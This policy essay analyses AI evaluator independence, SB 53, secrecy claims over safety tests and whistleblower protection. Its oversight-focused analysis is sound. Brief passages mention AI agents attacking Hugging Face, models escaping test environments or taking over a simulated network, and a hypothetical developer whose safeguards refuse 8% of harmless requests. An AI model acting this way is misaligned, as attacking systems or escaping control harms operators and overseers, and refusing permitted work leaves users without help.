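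### Who employs the evaluator?

AI companies are now making outside checks a larger part of their safety plans. In the essay proposing a slowdown in development, Amodei said embedded evaluators would get "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops", according to Townhall. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Amodei had named the research group METR as a possible evaluator.

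| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|
| New York hiring audits | The employer | The employer |
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat's experiment | Chance | A central pool |
| METR, as a voluntary embedded evaluator | The AI company | Others, if METR takes no money from AI companies |
| Accenture at Anthropic, as reported | Anthropic | Anthropic |

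The reported Accenture contract resembles Gujarat's old system. It would pay $200 million a year on average, which is less than 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of around $70 billion, so the firm could afford to lose it. But the people who do the work may depend on it much more than the firm does. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned less than 1% of its revenue from the energy company Enron, yet it approved Enron's misleading accounts. Accenture's size is therefore a weak guarantee of honesty, though this doesn't suggest that the firm will be dishonest.

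The contract's terms matter at least as much as its price. If Accenture can report only to Anthropic's executives, it is in effect an internal adviser. It would be much more like an auditor if it could report a serious problem to a regulator without Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic couldn't dismiss it for doing so.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but its critics point to less direct ties. The American Conservative says Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, partly funds METR. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. David Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

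A group can refuse payment from AI companies and still depend on a donor with ties to one, so METR's statement and its critics' claims can both be true. How much this matters depends on the donor's share of METR's budget and its influence over METR's work, and The American Conservative doesn't quantify either. According to the magazine, Karnofsky's family tie is to Anthropic's leadership, not to anyone at METR. Any pressure on METR would therefore have to come through the donor, which is a much weaker link than a plant paying its own auditor.

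Evaluators can also be biased without any pressure. Those who share friends and beliefs with a company's staff may find its explanations more convincing than a stranger would. The critics seem to suspect both that METR might be too lenient towards Anthropic and that it might exaggerate the dangers of AI in general, and so support the rules that Anthropic wants. A harsh report on Anthropic would be evidence against leniency, but it wouldn't rule out exaggeration.

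METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but this doesn't show whether METR is lenient toward Anthropic either, because OpenAI is Anthropic's competitor. A more informative check would be for METR and a group with no ties to Anthropic to test the same Anthropic model independently, then compare results.

An evaluator that takes no money from a company still needs access to its models. As long as access is voluntary, the company can withdraw it after an embarrassing report, and other companies may prefer a gentler evaluator. The September accord at the White House has a similar weakness, since a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire a different one or leave the accord.

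A law could give evaluators more protection, but the cost would burden smaller developers most, as other compliance costs do. If a law required every large developer to buy an evaluation as expensive as the one Anthropic reportedly bought, the evaluation would cost 1% of annual revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year and 40% for one that makes $500 million. Most developers would probably need a far cheaper evaluation.

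A fund like Gujarat's central pool could address both problems. Developers could pay in a fixed percentage of revenue, so small companies would pay less. A public body could use the money to pay evaluators chosen at random from a vetted list, so no company could reward a lenient evaluator. The evaluators would need secure access to the models and would have to report serious problems to a regulator. They could then publish a summary that left out dangerous details, and a second team could check some of their results.

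## How can a real safeguard be told from a pretext?

An independent evaluator can report how dangerous a model is, but not why a company or a government wants to restrict it. Officials and voters can't read minds either. What they can do is compare a measure with what someone who cared only about the danger would have designed. Five questions help:

- Does the measure fit the stated danger?
- Would a less restrictive measure do as well?
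- Does it cost its proponent anything?
- Can outsiders check the evidence for it?
- Does it lapse if the danger doesn't appear?

### What the answers are worth

A measure fits badly if it exempts things that are just as dangerous as the ones it covers, or covers things that aren't dangerous. The Pentagon's order to contractors fit badly because it stopped them from using Claude even for non-military work. Honest legislators also write laws that fit badly, so it matters who gains from the misfit. The invented licensing law exempts models already on sale, and the companies that lobbied for it sell them. If it had exempted only start-ups, the misfit would have hurt those companies, and it would be hard to call the law their pretext.

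Whether a less restrictive measure would do as well often depends on how large the danger is. Suppose the licensing office has to test 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. The $20 million test misses 2% of dangerous models and a $1 million test misses 10%, so on average the expensive test lets through 0.2 dangerous models and the cheap test lets through one. The expensive test costs developers $1.9 billion more in total. If each dangerous model on the market has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expensive test avoids an extra $8 billion in expected harm and is worth the money. If the chance is 0.1%, it avoids an extra $0.8 billion, less than its extra cost. A company that campaigns against the cheap test may want to burden its competitors, or it may believe the chance is 1%.

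A measure's cost to its proponent is also ambiguous evidence. A company that spends $10 million a year complying with a rule comes out $40 million ahead if the rule keeps out a competitor that would have taken $50 million of its profit. Offering the proponent a version with the same safety benefit but less commercial advantage can help reveal its motive. For example, a legislator could propose that the state pay start-ups' testing fees. If a company supported the original law but fought this amendment, its motive would be more suspect, although it might simply object to the use of public money.

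Anthropic faced something like this choice over the revenue threshold in California's SB 53, which spares smaller developers the heaviest duties. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Anthropic praised the exemption and said smaller companies shouldn't bear unnecessary burdens. This support counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, but the company gave up little by offering it if few companies that small could threaten its business.

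Outsiders can check some dangers much more easily than others. Britain's AI Security Institute could test whether Mythos Preview was able to take over a simulated network, but nobody can test whether a swarm of agents will be able to seize the internet within a year. Someone who makes an untestable claim isn't necessarily lying, and a company with selfish motives, such as a cigarette maker, can point to a danger that anyone can verify.

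An expiry date forces a measure's supporters to show that the danger still exists. But ten years without an AI-assisted pandemic wouldn't show whether the danger was imaginary or the measure worked. A company acting in bad faith might also accept an expiry date, because a few years without new competitors could be all it needs. It is better to say in advance what evidence would end the measure, such as repeated tests in which people with the model get no further towards a weapon than people with a search engine.

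No single sign proves that a safeguard is a pretext, but several together can be stronger evidence. Suppose a pretext is three times as likely as a sincere measure to be poorly matched to the danger it is supposed to address, and also three times as likely to rest on evidence that nobody can check. An observer who starts at even odds should put the chance of a pretext at 75% after seeing one of these signs and 90% after seeing both. The 90% figure assumes that the signs are independent. A law that legislators wrote in a hurry after an accident might show both signs for the same innocent reason, and the chance of a pretext would then be lower.

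### When secrecy serves the people who ask for it

The evidence is often hard to check because whoever holds it says disclosing it would do harm. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, suggest how to judge such claims. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, who can't easily see what the agent does. Cofone and Strandburg treat companies and public agencies that make important decisions about people as agents of the public.

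These agents tend to defend secrecy by saying that people would game the system or that competitors would copy it. Either claim may be true. But secrecy also hides careless or biased work, so the agents benefit from exaggerating both dangers. Cofone and Strandburg therefore wouldn't let them decide alone what to disclose.

They argue that disclosure makes gaming a serious threat only if

- the system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what it is supposed to measure,
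- the disclosed information concerns something people can change,
- changing it is worth the cost to them, and
- the change improves their result without making them more deserving.

One of their examples is a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service and uses volunteering as a sign of devotion. If it requires ten hours a week for five years, it can safely publish the rule, because few uncommitted people would do 2,600 hours of unpaid work for a better chance at a job. If it requires only a single ten-hour stint, applicants could easily game the rule, but the rule would be a poor one even if it were secret, since people volunteer for a day for all sorts of reasons.

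Cofone and Strandburg would look at the system's mistakes for clues about the agent's motives. Suppose the charity has 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom are truly committed, and its ten-hour rule accepts 190 of those and 400 of the other 800. A charity that accepts so many uncommitted applicants can't convincingly say it keeps the rule secret to avoid accepting more. It may be hiding how little effort it put into the rule. If it accepted only 20 uncommitted applicants and turned away 80 committed ones, its fear of gaming would be much more believable, because it would already be rejecting good applicants to avoid bad ones.

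A lopsided pattern of mistakes justifies asking for an explanation, but it doesn't prove bad faith. A food aid office should probably accept some families who don't qualify, because refusing a hungry family is worse. A very accurate system can be fragile. Police who know that only gang members use a certain hideout can identify members by watching the door, but only until the gang finds out and moves.

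The paper is about decisions that affect people, but the same reasoning applies to a developer that withholds safety test results. Suppose two developers have tested how well their safeguards separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0.1% | 8% |
| Developer B | 8% | 0.1% |

Two AI companies, A and B, both say that publishing their safeguard test results would help attackers. A already annoys paying customers to stop attackers, so its concern is credible. B's safeguards fail about once in every 12 or 13 attempts, so an attacker hardly needs the results, and publishing them would embarrass B. B might reply that the harmful requests its model answers are mostly minor, which an inspector could check.

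What a developer withholds also matters. The exact wording of a prompt that defeated the safeguards would help an attacker, but the failure rate, the number of attempts and the fact that the company changed the test halfway through would not. Test questions are also worth keeping secret, because they stop working if another developer trains its model on them. A developer could therefore publish the rates and show the questions only to a regulator.

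Trade secrecy is a weaker excuse. Cofone and Strandburg accept it only where disclosure would stop a company from recovering what it spent on an invention. That could justify keeping a new training method secret, but not the fact that a model failed a weapons test, because a competitor can't copy anything from that result. Cofone and Strandburg add that a market rewards quality only if buyers can judge it, and buyers can't judge protection against a rare disaster.

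Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document must justify the redaction. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that it would be better not to require confidential information at all. By Cofone and Strandburg's reasoning, that is a bad idea because each developer would then judge its own excuse for withholding information. The associations' better objection was that criminals or foreign spies could steal the risk summaries that developers send to the state.

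This approach works less well for the most serious dangers. Testers can agree on whether a model has written a working cyberattack, but nobody knows how many of the models that developers judged safe could help someone start a pandemic. Cofone and Strandburg say that a decision-maker that can't estimate its error rates fails a minimum standard. That standard seems fair for hiring software but harsh for a weapons test, where even a careful developer may have to admit that it doesn't know its error rates.

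### Three measures compared

| | California's revenue threshold | Restricted access to cyber capabilities | Joint slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the danger? | Partly, since small developers can build dangerous models | Yes, while defenders fix flaws | Yes for self-improving AI, poorly for escapes from test environments |
| Would less do? | Probably not, since the law is already light | Perhaps, with published criteria and appeals | Perhaps, with limits set by law |
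| Costs its proponent? | A little | Some sales, though it may please big customers | Possibly nothing, if everyone slows down |
| Can outsiders check? | Revenue yes, computing power rarely | Partly | Barely |
| Lapses? | No, but the state reviews it yearly | No fixed date, but access has widened | Depends on terms not yet written |

SB 53's revenue threshold fits the law's safety aim poorly. The trade associations pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model, and Governor Newsom's working group had warned against thresholds of this kind. That argument is correct, even though a large developer might use it to burden smaller competitors. The threshold better fits another of the law's aims, which is to promote competition. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the law's findings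 state that transparency can advance competition as well as accountability.

The misfit spares small companies, so it is poor evidence of a plot by large ones. Late amendments spared more small companies by raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A developer below the threshold that trains a frontier model must still report critical incidents, but its public report need only cover basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

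The law's computing threshold may exempt increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball estimates that AI algorithms become around 400% more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations to train with only a fifth as many a year later, and the new model would be exempt. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. How much this matters depends on whether an exempt developer ever builds a model capable of catastrophe.

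Restricted cyber access does well on fit because outsiders confirmed much of the danger. It is harder to tell whether developers choose users fairly, since OpenAI hasn't named the organisations with full access to Astra. Error rates could help here too, if developers published how many applicants they refused, by company size, and an inspector checked the refusals. If the inspector found that developers wrongly refused 30% of qualified small security firms but only 2% of large ones, they would have to explain the difference. The figures would also show whether restrictions meant to stop criminals were mostly keeping out competitors.

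The joint slowdown is the hardest to judge because AI companies hold most of the evidence on self-improving AI, and nobody has settled whether the limits would preserve each company's lead or let others catch up.

### Remedies and what they cost

Governments with their own experts depend less on a developer's account of the danger. A testing office with 50 specialists earning $800,000 each would cost $40 million a year in salaries, as much as two tests under the hypothetical licensing law. That is a small sum compared with the harm a bad rule could do. The greater drawback may be political, because officials who can judge every model are also better placed to invent a reason to block one.

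Researchers outside government could check both the companies and the officials, but they often lack the computing power. SB 53 sets up a group to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably at the University of California. That provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it. Even with enough computing power, researchers would need a developer's permission to test its closed model. A law could require developers to give vetted researchers access, but this would risk leaks and give whoever did the vetting power over which critics got in.

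Liability doesn't create a licence that an incumbent could exploit, but it deters poorly when the damage exceeds what a company owns. Suppose a company worth $2 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million, which gives it far too little reason to be careful. A company worth $1 trillion would face the full $1 billion expected loss. The law could require small developers to buy insurance, but that would bring back a barrier to entry.

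Expiry dates are easy to write into a law, and they end rules that would otherwise survive only because nobody got around to repealing them. But each renewal gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the rule, and companies may put off expensive safety work if they expect the rule to lapse. For restricted models, a much shorter period could work. Access might widen after 90 days unless the developer showed an independent reviewer that serious flaws remained unfixed.

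Ball proposes that the government license and oversee several private regulators, and that AI developers be free to join one. If the regulator certified that a developer met a high standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over what its customers do with its models. Ball wants the regulators to compete on cost and methods, so that a bad approach wouldn't bind the whole industry. The regulators would oversee companies rather than individual models, because models change too quickly. They could also pass safety information between developers that might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

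Competition among the regulators could improve their methods, but developers might also choose the most lenient one, as polluting plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, but they would depend on a government competent enough to notice it happening. The plan also shifts a cost to victims. Someone who lost money in an AI-assisted fraud might be unable to sue the developer, and the fraudster might be impossible to find. Joining would be voluntary, but a start-up that couldn't afford certification would face lawsuits that its larger competitors were protected from.

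### Who can safely report a problem

Most of these remedies fail if nobody learns that a company broke its promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an American advocacy group that favours AI regulation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Earlier versions of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Whistleblowers therefore matter more than they would under a law with inspectors.

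SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law's disclosure rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

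Late amendments removed contractors from this whistleblower protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that this excludes third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the amendments also narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The omission of contractors looks worse now that AI companies promise to invite embedded evaluators into their offices. An Accenture employee working inside Anthropic, for example, would probably not be covered.

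Suppose 10 employees and 20 outside evaluators know that a company skipped a required test. Each has a 5% chance of reporting it if legally protected and a 1% chance if not. If the law protects only the employees, the chance that at least one person reports it is about 51%. If it protects everyone, the chance is about 79%. The gain would be smaller if people who work together tended to stay silent together.

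The trade associations objected to the whistleblower rules for other reasons. They said California already protects employees who report illegal conduct, so AI companies don't need special rules, and that people can disagree about what counts as a substantial danger. Existing law protects an employee outside the safety team who reports that her company broke SB 53. It may not protect her if she reports a danger that breaks no law, and new technology is especially likely to create such dangers. Governor Newsom's working group had made the same point when it suggested that legislators consider broader protection. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* found that the working group's recommendations still fell short of international best practice.

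With wider protection, more people could also make mistaken accusations, or reveal dangerous details while trying to prove correct ones. SB 53 reduces the danger of leaks by sending reports to officials and exempting them from public records requests. Protecting contractors in the same way would add little risk, since they already have access to the information.

### From policy work to AI companies

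The people who write and enforce AI rules often move between government, research groups and AI companies. Singer and colleagues note that six of the 18 writers and advisers behind the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* had changed jobs by the time it appeared in November 2026. As mentioned above, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic, Dean Ball to OpenAI and Michael Chen to the state office. Two others joined Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and one joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group.

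Cuéllar had also been one of the three leaders of Newsom's working group. SB 53, which applies to Anthropic, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. Nothing in the notes suggests that he or anyone else did anything wrong. A company may well behave better if it employs someone who helped design the rules, and a state office that hires a specialist will be harder to mislead.

Such moves can influence policy even without misconduct. Someone who expects to work in the industry may avoid recommending what its leaders would find unreasonable, perhaps without noticing. Some of the pressure favours stricter rules, because a compliance expert is worth more to a company when the rules are strict and complicated.

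The Carnegie notes at least let readers take these moves into account, although people often don't discount advice enough when they learn of a possible conflict of interest. Readers can also check whether a recommendation holds up on its merits, and whether contributors who stayed outside the industry agree with it. A stricter rule makes sense for people with power over individual companies, such as officials who decide whether to investigate a developer. A state could bar them for, say, two years from joining a company they had regulated. But some of the best candidates might then turn down the government job and go straight to the company.
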